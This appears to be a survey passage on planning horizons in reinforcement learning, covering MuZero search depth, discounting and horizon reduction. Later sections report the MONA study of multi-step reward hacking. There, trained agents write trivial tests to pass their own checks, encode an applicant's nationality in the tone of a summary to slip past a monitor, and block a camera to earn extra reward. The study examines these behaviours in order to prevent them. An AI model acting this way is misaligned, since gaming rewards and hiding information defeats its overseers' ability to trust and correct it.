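*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) introduces PL-MPC, which adds three changes to TD-M(PC)². PL-MPC's value targets include three rewards instead of one before the next value estimate, using recorded rewards where possible and predicted ones otherwise. Its policy imitates the planner's actions more strongly when they come from successful episodes. Its planner subtracts up to half the standard deviation of several value estimates from each terminal value.

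In the earlier example, suppose a plan C has the same predicted rewards as B and ends in a state whose value five value functions estimate at 44, 54, 64, 74 and 84. The average is 64, higher than B's 60. The standard deviation is about 14, so the full penalty lowers C's value to 57. If the five estimates for B are the same, B gets no penalty and the planner picks B instead of C.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues tested PL-MPC on 13 humanoid tasks. Its average return was higher than that of TD-M(PC)² on eight tasks and lower on the other five. The table shows the two tasks with the largest gains and the effect of removing each change.

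| | Balancing, hard version | Hurdles |
|---|---|---|
| TD-M(PC)² | 98 | 199 |
| PL-MPC | 387 | 466 |
| PL-MPC with one-reward targets | 186 | 530 |
| PL-MPC without the uncertainty penalty | 206 | 296 |
| PL-MPC without return-weighted imitation | 272 | 231 |

The results varied greatly between training runs. PL-MPC's standard deviations over three seeds were 255 and 200, and its gains over TD-M(PC)² were only about two standard errors. The penalty appears to help on both tasks. Longer targets helped with balancing but may have hurt performance on hurdles. On a real robot arm fitting a wrench over a nut, PL-MPC succeeded in 74% of 31 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

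### Do the repairs change the best horizon?

Both groups kept TD-MPC2's three-step plans in their main experiments, so their gains didn't come from longer plans, and the experiments don't show which horizon works best after the repair. In theory, the best horizon should stay the same or get shorter as the value function becomes more accurate, because extra model steps have less error to remove. A longer horizon could work better if closer agreement between the planner and the policy also produced data that made the model more accurate.

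PL-MPC's default settings use three steps for both the plan and the value targets. If lengthening both improved performance, the cause might be faster learning from recorded rewards rather than the longer plan. To separate these effects, an experiment could keep the targets at three rewards and train TD-MPC2 and each repaired agent on the humanoid tasks with plans of 1, 3 and 10 steps. If only TD-MPC2 improved with longer plans, the extra steps would mainly be compensating for its poor value estimates.

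## MuZero: how deep the search tree needs to be

TD-MPC compares plans of equal length, while MuZero's tree search explores promising action sequences more deeply than others. MuZero builds on AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi by searching with the exact rules of each game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) showed that MuZero matched that strength while learning its own model, and also set a new record on 57 Atari games.

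### How the search works

Like TD-MPC, MuZero has an encoder that produces latent states and a dynamics network that predicts the reward and the next latent state. A prediction network estimates each latent state's value and assigns each action a probability, called the prior.

The current latent state is the root of the tree. Each simulation then adds one state, in three stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest score, until it reaches an action it has not yet tried. The score is Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). Q is the average return found so far through that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is the prior. N(s,a) counts how often the search has taken the action, N(s) is the total for all actions in that state, and c is about 1.25.
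2. **Expansion.** The dynamics network predicts the reward and state that follow the untried action. The prediction network supplies the new state's value and priors.
3. **Backup.** For every action on the path, the search adds up the discounted rewards from there to the new state, plus the new state's discounted value, and updates the average Q.

Suppose the search has taken action A eight times, with an average return of 0.5, and action B once, with a return of 0.4. Their priors are 0.7 and 0.3. A scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/9 = 0.79, and B scores 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.96, so the next simulation goes through B. If that simulation reaches a good state, B's average rises, more simulations go through B, and the branch gets deeper.

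After the last simulation, the agent samples an action with probabilities based on how often the search took each action from the root. Training moves the prior towards these probabilities, so the next search starts from a better guess.

Every backup in MuZero's search includes a terminal value, so a shallow tree shortens the plan without changing the objective, as in TD-MPC. In Go, the value function estimates who will win the game, no matter how few moves the tree contains.

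### Depth, simulations and unroll length

The number of simulations determines how many states the tree contains, but not how deep it is. Fifty simulations could produce a single line of 50 steps or a one-step tree with 50 different actions. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng et al., 2025) measured the depth of MuZero's trees on 26 Atari games. With 50 simulations, the average depth was 14.5 steps and the maximum depth averaged 48.5.

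The search tree deepens slowly as simulations increase. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found an average depth of about 15 with 400 simulations in 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. Reaching a depth of 30 took more than 10,000 simulations. In Pong, 50 simulations were enough for a depth of 15, probably because there are far fewer actions to try at each step.

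A simulation can also add more than one state to the tree. *TransZero* (2025) expands two or three layers at once. It used 4 simulations per action in a grid world where MuZero used 25, and 2 in a moon-landing game where MuZero used 50, and learned about as efficiently as MuZero in both.

The unroll length is the number of steps the model predicts from a real state during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues used an unroll length of five for every game, while their search ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The search therefore regularly applies the model more times in a row than in training.

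### Search for learning, data and acting

Hamrick and colleagues tested how much MuZero depends on search in eight tasks. Three were robot tasks from the Control Suite: making an acrobot swing up under sparse rewards, a cheetah run, and a humanoid stand. The others were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified maze game called Minipacman, 9×9 Go, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make the level unsolvable.

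MuZero uses search to compute training targets for its policy, to choose the actions that generate training data, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues built versions that used search for only some of these purposes. Versions that didn't use search to compute targets used a one-step tree instead, and versions that didn't use it to choose actions sampled them from the policy prior. None of the three versions used search in the final test. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained agent and 100 is the score of full MuZero.

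| Task | Search for targets | Search for data | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A minimal version, with one-step targets and no search for acting, had a median of 46.7. Most of full MuZero's improvement over this version came from searching during training, and searching in the final test added only the last ten points.

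Acrobot and Go were large exceptions to the median. Without search in the final test, the agent lost two thirds of its score on Acrobot, and its win rate in Go against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%.

In Sokoban, the agent learned nothing from one-step targets, even though search chose its moves during training. When the targets came from a deep tree, it learned to solve most levels without any search at test time.

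### Limiting the depth of the tree

In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or set no limit, while keeping the number of simulations the same. They trained ten agents for each setting, or five in Go. The limit made little difference in most tasks, and two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

The appendix reports the rank correlation between the depth limit and the score. A value of 1 would mean that deeper trees always scored higher, and −1 that they always scored lower.

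| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 0.96 |
| Sokoban | 0.59 |
| Acrobot | 0.55 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.52 |
| Humanoid | −0.01 |
| Cheetah | −0.14 |
| Hero | −0.27 |
| Minipacman | −0.88 |

The correlations for Humanoid, Cheetah and Hero are too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlations for the other five tasks are clear, but they measure how consistent the effect was, not how large. In Go, an extra step of depth almost always helped, but two steps could still have provided much of the benefit.

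All the agents in this experiment searched only during training and chose their moves in the final test from the prior alone. The two-step result in Go is therefore "reasonable" relative to an agent that wins 40% of its games, not the full agent that wins 72%. It shows that shallow trees can train a fairly good policy, but the experiment didn't test how well an agent would play if it used shallow trees to choose its moves.

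The discount factor was 0.995 in the Atari and robot tasks, so an agent whose search tree was two steps deep still had an objective horizon of 200 decisions.

A depth limit also makes the tree wider when the number of simulations stays the same. Sokoban has five actions, so a complete two-step tree contains 30 states. With 25 simulations, a two-step search could cover almost every pair of moves. In Go, a two-step tree has thousands of states and the agent had 150 simulations, so the search still relied heavily on the prior to pick which moves to examine.

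Another experiment used the search's selection formula only near the root and sampled from the prior deeper in the tree. This made no detectable difference outside Go, where there was borderline evidence that using the formula at greater depth helped. A further experiment varied the number of simulations per move during training. More simulations generally improved the policy in every task, although the largest numbers did worse than moderate ones in many tasks. In Ms. Pacman, the agent learned well with only two simulations per move.

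### More search after training

Hamrick and colleagues also varied the number of simulations that trained agents used on every task except Go. Searching with the usual number of simulations raised the score by 7.4 percentage points compared with no search. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Scores on Acrobot and Sokoban still improved slightly with more search, while scores on Minipacman fell.

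Replacing the learned model with the true simulator removed this drop, but the median gain over the usual budget was only about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of that gain may be unfair, because the simulator contained information that the agent couldn't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

Agents trained on a few Minipacman mazes and tested on new ones showed a similar pattern. With the learned model, more search helped slightly up to 125 simulations, and then the score fell sharply. With the true simulator, the score took longer to fall but was declining once the search reached 3,125 simulations. Model error can't explain that decline, so the value function or the prior must have contributed.

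### Why unfamiliar actions mislead the search

The problem with the value function is clearer with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper, ignores the prior and picks the action with the highest estimated return. When Hamrick and colleagues switched trained agents to this method, performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead at all five actions and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than sampling from the prior.

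The value function learns mostly from states that the agent visits, so its estimates are less reliable after actions the agent rarely takes. A search that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick overestimated actions. Suppose the best of five actions has a value of 0.8, which the network estimates correctly. The other four have a value of 0.5, but their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each of the four has a 16% chance of looking better than the best action, and about half the time at least one of them will. MuZero's usual search is less prone to this problem because it rarely tries actions with a low prior and averages many estimates instead of taking the maximum.

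The learned model has the same weakness. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence would actually earn. The error grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's own policy, and was larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

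The model's errors on unfamiliar policies limit how much planning can improve a policy. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later. If the model can't predict that an unfamiliar strategy would earn more reward, searching deeper with that model won't reveal it.

He and colleagues then tested planning with and without the prior. They replaced the value function with random rollouts in the model so that value errors could not affect the result. Without the prior, search with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, it improved on the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout.

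This test is harsher than normal use, in which MuZero relies on its value function instead of random rollouts. In the landing task, the rollouts could last up to 128 steps, although the model had trained on 10-step sequences. The full agents did much better with search than without it throughout training. The two studies still complement each other, because Hamrick and colleagues found failures with a perfect model and a learned value function, while He and colleagues found them with a learned model and no value function. The prior protects the search from both kinds of error by keeping it close to familiar behaviour, but this also limits what a deeper tree can find.

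### Why longer searches help in Go

In the original study, MuZero trained at Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and its strength was still rising when its search was extended to 10 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules, as search time increased. In Atari, the policy prior alone already played well. Search raised the average score slightly up to about 100 simulations, after which the score levelled off, with a small decline for much longer searches.

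These results are compatible with those of Hamrick and colleagues. They measured the 4.7-point drop on seven tasks that did not include Go, and search greatly improved performance in Go in their other experiments. Both studies found that very long searches add little in Atari.

One reason for the difference is that MuZero learns a better model of Go than of the Atari games. Guei and colleagues trained a network to turn MuZero's latent states back into images. In Go and Gomoku, the predicted positions stayed close to the real ones over whole games, despite some blurred or misplaced stones. In the Atari games, the predictions matched well for five steps, the unroll length, and then became much less accurate.

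Errors in Go also partly cancel out. Guei and colleagues found that the value estimates along a predicted line were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their average was more accurate than the individual estimates. If 15 estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.08. Averaging would not reduce an error that all 15 shared. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, which suggests that the errors there were mostly in the same direction.

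They then ran each trained agent with different numbers of simulations. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, made no difference in Pong, and lowered scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once it reached thousands of simulations. They had trained these agents with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so agents trained with larger searches might do better with thousands of simulations.

How much search helps also depends on how performance is measured. Pong has a maximum score, and a good policy reaches it without search. In Go and chess, researchers measure a program's strength by its results against other programs, and a slightly better move can still decide a game between two very strong players.

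### Chess with exact rules

Chess engines show what longer searches achieve when the model is perfect. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program for two and a half days on eight GPUs and tested it against the engine Stockfish. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 100-point advantage means an expected score of 64%.

| Searches per move | None | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
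|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1,658 | 2,456 | 2,925 | 3,114 | 3,251 |

The first hundred searches added about 800 points. At moderate budgets, doubling the number of searches added about 81 points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137. That last figure may be slightly too low, because the largest runs examined 16 positions in parallel, which makes each search a little less effective. With 600 searches, the program's preferred move matched its 10,000-search choice in only 72% of positions.

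More search doesn't always improve play, even when the search uses the exact rules of the game. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes odds chess, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces and has to rely on its opponent making mistakes. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, plays better with more search only up to about 800 positions per move when it starts without its queen, and 20,000 when it starts without a knight. Beyond that, it begins to play like an ordinary top engine, which is weaker at odds chess, probably because the search models the opponent as stronger than it is.

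The best amount of search for training can be much smaller than the best amount for playing. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained AlphaZero on 9×9 Go with 2 to 64 simulations per move, keeping the total number of simulations fixed. About eight simulations per move worked best, because larger searches left the agent with fewer updates to its network.

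Cutting search in the wrong positions can still damage training. Braun reduced search in positions where a network predicted that searching would change little. With the same average compute, the move probabilities were closer to those of a deep search, but the agents ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. Many of the shallow searches had mostly reproduced the network's existing preferences, and Braun suggests that the network learned little from them.

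### Deeper trees with the same number of simulations

All these comparisons of search budgets change the width of the tree as well as its depth. Huang and colleagues came closer to varying depth alone. Their agent, OptionZero, learns to treat common sequences of actions, such as moving up three times in a row, as a single step, so 50 simulations can reach further ahead. They tested it on the 26 Atari games with sequences of up to three or six actions. Scores are scaled so that a human player gets 100%.

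| Longest sequence | Average tree depth | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action (MuZero) | 14.5 | 923% | 328% |
| 3 actions | 20.7 | 1,054% | 392% |
| 6 actions | 24.9 | 1,026% | 330% |

Moderately deeper trees went with higher scores, but the deepest trees did not score highest. In Hero, shallower trees went with higher scores. As the longest sequence grew from one action to six, the average depth fell from 22 to 12 steps and the score rose from 13,568 to 19,919. OptionZero also plays its learned sequences in the real game, which changes the data it learns from, so the gains may come partly from better exploration or faster learning instead of deeper search.

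### How demanding the tasks are

Hamrick and colleagues suspect that even Sokoban, like many popular benchmarks, may not require much sophisticated reasoning. Their results support this for six of the eight tasks, where an agent that trained with search but played without it kept at least 87% of the full score. A median over such tasks is a poor guide to a game like Go, where playing without search reduced the score by 44%.

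But a task can be hard even if an agent plays it well without search. The Sokoban agent learned nothing from one-step targets, but with targets from deeper trees, even two-step ones, its policy network learned to play reasonably well without search. The agent needed search during training to become useful, but removing it afterwards would lower performance only slightly, because much of the lookahead had already taken place.

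Acrobot depended on search in the final test even more than Go did, although it is a physical control task with no opponent. The version that used search only for its targets earned no reward in Acrobot until Hamrick and colleagues also trained its model to predict observations, so the original failure was at least partly due to a poor model.

The two-step result is least certain for hard strategic games. The Go experiments used a small board and an amateur-level opponent, and higher depth limits still did better almost every time. Schrittwieser et al. and Braun tested much stronger play, but they varied the amount of search without limiting its depth. They found that a small search budget makes play much weaker in full-size Go and chess, but they did not test how much of the lost strength a wide two-step tree could recover.

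## Shortening the objective instead of the plan

A MuZero agent with a two-step search tree still plays to win, because its value function estimates the final result. Shortening the objective removes later rewards from what the agent maximises. Designers can do this by leaving out the value function; without one, the original Dreamer failed on tasks with delayed consequences. They can also lower the discount factor, or score each step without credit for what happens afterwards.

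### Where the choice flips

Suppose one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 10 after 20 steps. The delayed reward has a present value of 10γ²⁰.

| Discount factor γ | Objective horizon | Value of 1 now | Value of 10 after 20 steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 1 | 0.12 | Take 1 now |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 | 1.22 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1 | 8.18 | Wait |

The two actions have equal discounted value when 10γ²⁰ = 1, so the agent's choice changes at γ = 10^(−1/20), or about 0.89. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore has no effect on the reward it earns, but lowering it from 0.9 to 0.88 reduces that reward by 90%. Most tasks involve many choices with different delays, so the losses usually build up more gradually.

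At the flip, the objective horizon is about nine steps, less than half the delay. A large enough reward can influence the agent from far beyond this horizon. If the delayed reward were 1,000, the agent would wait for it at any γ above 0.71, where the horizon is 3.4 steps. An objective that counts only the first five steps of reward would ignore the delayed reward whatever its size. This difference matters to anyone who shortens an objective to stop an agent from pursuing distant goals.

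### Experiments that change the objective horizon

Some of the best evidence comes from model-free agents, since the discount factor has the same meaning with or without a world model. In the Swimmer benchmark, a simulated robot swims for 1,000 steps. Some training methods score over 300, while others level off below 120. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (2022) attributes the gap to discounting. At γ = 0.99, the last step has a weight of about 0.00004, so the agents swim fast at the start and neglect the rest of the episode. This behaviour is optimal for their discounted objective, but researchers report the undiscounted total, which the higher-scoring methods maximise directly. The two groups also search for policies in different ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon.

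A cleaner experiment comes from OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) took a skilled agent with an objective horizon of 180 seconds, or about 1,350 decisions, and kept training it with different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the starting agent, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller. An objective covering three minutes of a roughly 45-minute game was therefore too short for the best play.

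The experiment probably understates how much a short objective can hurt, because the agent also received rewards for things like collecting resources. These rewards come long before the end of the game, so a short-sighted agent still has something useful to pursue. If the only reward were for winning, an agent with a three-minute horizon would learn little from the first half hour.

OpenAI Five again shows that a long objective doesn't require long training sequences. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that the agent's discount factor was about 0.99984, which corresponds to an objective horizon of roughly 14 minutes. Training sent gradients back through only 16 decisions, or 2.1 seconds of play.

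### When a lower discount helps

A longer objective is also harder to learn, so a lower discount factor can raise the score even when waiting for later rewards would be better. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, could improve if the discount factor started low and rose during training. The agent first learns about immediate rewards, then gradually takes later ones into account.

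The effect of the discount factor can depend on the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search algorithm while it ran. With two reward functions, higher discount factors consistently improved performance, especially on larger problems. With a third, which shifted the rewards adaptively, higher discount factors slowed the search, and the default of 0.99 gave the most effective learning. The paper describes a tradeoff between covering a long horizon and learning stably.

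That tradeoff doesn't hold everywhere. In *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a higher discount factor made learning more stable when exploration noise was high, but a lower one worked better when there was little noise.

Low discount factors can also make learning harder. With γ = 0.8, a reward 50 steps away changes an action's value by only about 0.00001 of the reward's size, and a neural network may fail to learn such a small difference. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether small gaps between action values explained poor performance on a chain of states. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made the gaps 100 times larger but hardly changed the results. Adding 100 to every value, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values, also had little effect. The paper proposes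 learning values on a logarithmic scale. A poor score at a low discount factor may therefore occur because the agent failed to learn the short objective, as well as because that objective leaves out later rewards.

In offline learning, a lower discount factor makes the agent more cautious. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that lowering the discount factor gives the same optimal values as pessimistic planning over a set of possible models. For example, if rewards are never negative, planning with γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99 is like assuming that every step has a 4% chance of ending all future reward. This limits the harm from overestimated values. In the paper's experiments, a lower discount factor alone gave reasonable performance on small problems and D4RL data. The benefit comes from reducing errors, as in the theory of planning from scarce data,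 so it may disappear as the value function improves.

### Horizon reduction with a long objective

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents on up to a billion recorded steps from four very hard OGBench tasks. They kept γ at 0.999 for all four, which gives an objective horizon of 1,000 steps. The "horizon reduction" in the title refers instead to reducing the number of learning updates between a reward and the earlier states that depend on it, and the distance to the target that the policy has to reach.

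With one-step returns, information about a reward 1,000 steps away must pass through 1,000 value estimates, each of which can add an error. With 25-step returns built from recorded rewards, it passes through only 40.

Park and colleagues tested this on an artificial combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states. A correct action moves the agent forward, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. As the lock got longer, an agent that learned from one-step returns got worse faster than one that learned from 64-step returns. Both fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's value estimates were much further from the true values. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

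A high-level policy shortens the task by choosing a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, which a low-level policy then tries to reach. SHARSA combines subgoals with multi-step returns. It draws 32 possible subgoals from a policy that imitates the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates for data sets of a billion recorded steps, except for the maze, which had 100 million.

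| Task | One-step returns | Multi-step returns | Subgoals with imitation only | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Moving eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 36% | 91% | 27% | 53% |

Multi-step returns made the largest difference in the maze and the 20-button puzzle, but the cube task needed subgoals. These gains aren't evidence for a short-sighted objective, because the agents still valued rewards hundreds of steps away.

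One variant, double SHARSA, shortens the objective for only part of the agent. Its low-level policy uses a discount factor of 1−1/n, where n is the distance to the subgoal, so the policy's objective horizon is 25 or 50 steps. The value function used to pick subgoals keeps its horizon of 1,000 steps. Double SHARSA solved the 20-button puzzle 98% of the time, so a short objective can work well for the low-level policy when its subgoals are chosen using a long one.

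Multi-step returns also have a drawback. If a recorded trajectory contains a good move followed by 20 wasted steps, a 25-step return undervalues the good move because it includes the delay. Park and colleagues note that their methods assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways horizon reduction can make it impossible to find the best policy. Collecting more data of the same kind would not fix this.

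### Scoring each step alone

Frequent rewards don't make an agent short-sighted if training still passes credit back from later steps. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers on different rewards and compared their behaviour with known strategies for gathering information. Rewarding the final outcome produced behaviour closest to full planning, while rewarding immediate progress produced behaviour closest to one-step lookahead. Behaviour also remained close to full planning when the transformers were rewarded at every step, with rewards designed to leave the best long-term policy unchanged.

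Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use one-step training to prevent a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. In multi-step reward hacking, at least two steps have to work together, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses the action that maximises

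r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. No reward from a later step affects the choice. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a hack that pays off later, unless the overseer approves of the first step.

MONA's formula resembles a one-step plan with a terminal value. But TD-MPC and Dreamer learn their value functions from the rewards that follow their actions, so a successful hack raises the value of the steps leading to it. MONA's approval, by contrast, must not depend on the observed consequences of the agent's actions.

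### MONA's three environments

In the test-driven development environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness but not for how well they cover the problem. The code's reward depends on how many of the model's own tests it passes. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to behave like a bad programmer at first, to leave room for improvement. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged.

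In the loan environment, the same kind of model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. The correct answers in the artificial data match nationality every time but match the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one with the same finances.

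The monitor did not cause this concealment. In one run, a coding mistake rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid the information in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

Camera Dropbox is a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the true score subtracts 1 for the second. Ignoring the step penalty, this reward hack earns a measured reward of 2 and a true score of 0.

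The next table compares results from ordinary training and MONA. The Camera Dropbox percentages come from the original study's released data, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

| Environment | Measured reward, ordinary | True performance, ordinary | Measured reward, MONA | True performance, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | High | Poor on separate, high-quality tests | Lower | Better on the same separate tests |
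| Loan applications | Above 0.4 | Decisions depend on nationality | About 0.4 | Nationality has no visible effect |
| Camera Dropbox | Up to 2 | 91.5% hacking, 7.7% intended behaviour | Up to 1 | 0% hacking, 99.9% intended behaviour |

In the two language-model environments, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, so differences in feedback can't explain the results. To check the loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

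MONA also removed hacking that an agent had already learned. In Camera Dropbox, training with MONA converged on the intended behaviour even when it started from a policy that always hacked, so MONA does more than prevent the agent from discovering the hack.

### Lengthening MONA's horizon

The two language-model environments have only two steps, so lengthening the horizon from one step to two turns MONA into ordinary training. The longer horizon raises the measured reward in both environments. In programming, it also lowers the quality of the code, and in the loan task, the reward rises because the agent starts using nationality.

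In Camera Dropbox, the horizon can be varied more gradually, from one step to the full 50. The approval came from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended. With accurate approval, a one-step agent learned the intended behaviour, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

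They also removed the approval altogether, which tests a short objective with nothing to replace the missing foresight. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. If the nearest box is five pushes from the hole, an agent that counts only three steps of reward has an expected return of −0.03 whatever it does. But the agent without approval hacked less than one with very noisy approval. Most of MONA's usefulness at short horizons therefore depends on the approval, while the short horizon prevents the hacking.

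The safe range of horizons depends on the length of the hack. In a modified game where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could look further ahead without hacking when the block required more boxes. A designer who doesn't know what hacks exist can't calculate the longest safe horizon in advance. A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee a higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem where a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91.

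### Does the overseer limit the agent?

An agent that gets its foresight from an overseer may never learn plans whose value the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues accept this objection and give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. MONA would probably not learn such a move, because the overseer would not approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and they don't recommend it for the systems of the time.

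An overseer can often recognise a good action without being able to think of it, which loosens the limit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals an expert's value function, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the optimal policy's value function, the agent is optimal. But the expert's value function assumes that the expert takes over after the next action, so the agent can improve on single moves but may miss a plan that needs three unusual moves in a row, each of which looks bad without the other two.

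The experiments give little evidence of how large the loss would be with a realistic overseer. Camera Dropbox used approval calculated from an ideal policy, which nobody would have in a hard task. In the programming environment, training with cruder approval still produced better code than ordinary training, but the episodes had only two steps.

Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with learned classifiers, which estimate whether an action belongs to intended or hacking behaviour. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails the task has few chances to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. The agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run, so the result doesn't show that learned approval must reduce intended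 behaviour this much either.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. A programming agent can still write code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns the stored answers. Stopping such hacks requires a better score for the step itself.

### A long-range model with a short objective

A world model learns from the difference between its predictions and what happens, and the agent's discount factor isn't used to calculate that difference. In the example at the start of the section, a model could predict the reward of 10 perfectly, and an agent with γ = 0.8 would still take the reward of 1. But an overseer can guide the agent by using the predictions to decide what to approve now.

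Suppose a warehouse robot can stack boxes quickly in an aisle or more slowly along a wall. The world model predicts that boxes in the aisle will block a delivery in two hours, so the overseer gives that action a low score. The robot stacks the boxes along the wall because doing so earns more approval now, although its objective doesn't include the delivery.

The benefit depends on how the overseer turns predictions into approval. If approval is the total reward that a perfect simulator predicts for the agent's own policy, the agent has much the same incentives as under ordinary training, so in effect it still pursues a long objective. With an imperfect simulator, the agent has no incentive to exploit parts of the real world that the simulator leaves out, but it may exploit the simulator's mistakes, as planners often do with learned models.

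Farquhar and colleagues tested a related setup in the loan environment, in which a frozen copy of the model made the decision after each summary and the resulting reward served as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. Removing the agent's control over its later actions did not prevent this, because the approval still depended on the outcome.

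| Source of the approval | Status |
|---|---|
| A score that doesn't depend on later outcomes | Tested in two-step language-model tasks |
| Exact long-range values for an ideal policy | Tested in Camera Dropbox |
| Outcomes produced by a frozen policy | Tested in the loan task, where hacking returned |
| Learned classifiers | Small pilot in Camera Dropbox |
| Forecasts from a prediction market or research team | Proposed |
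| Simulated outcomes of the agent's own policy | Proposed |

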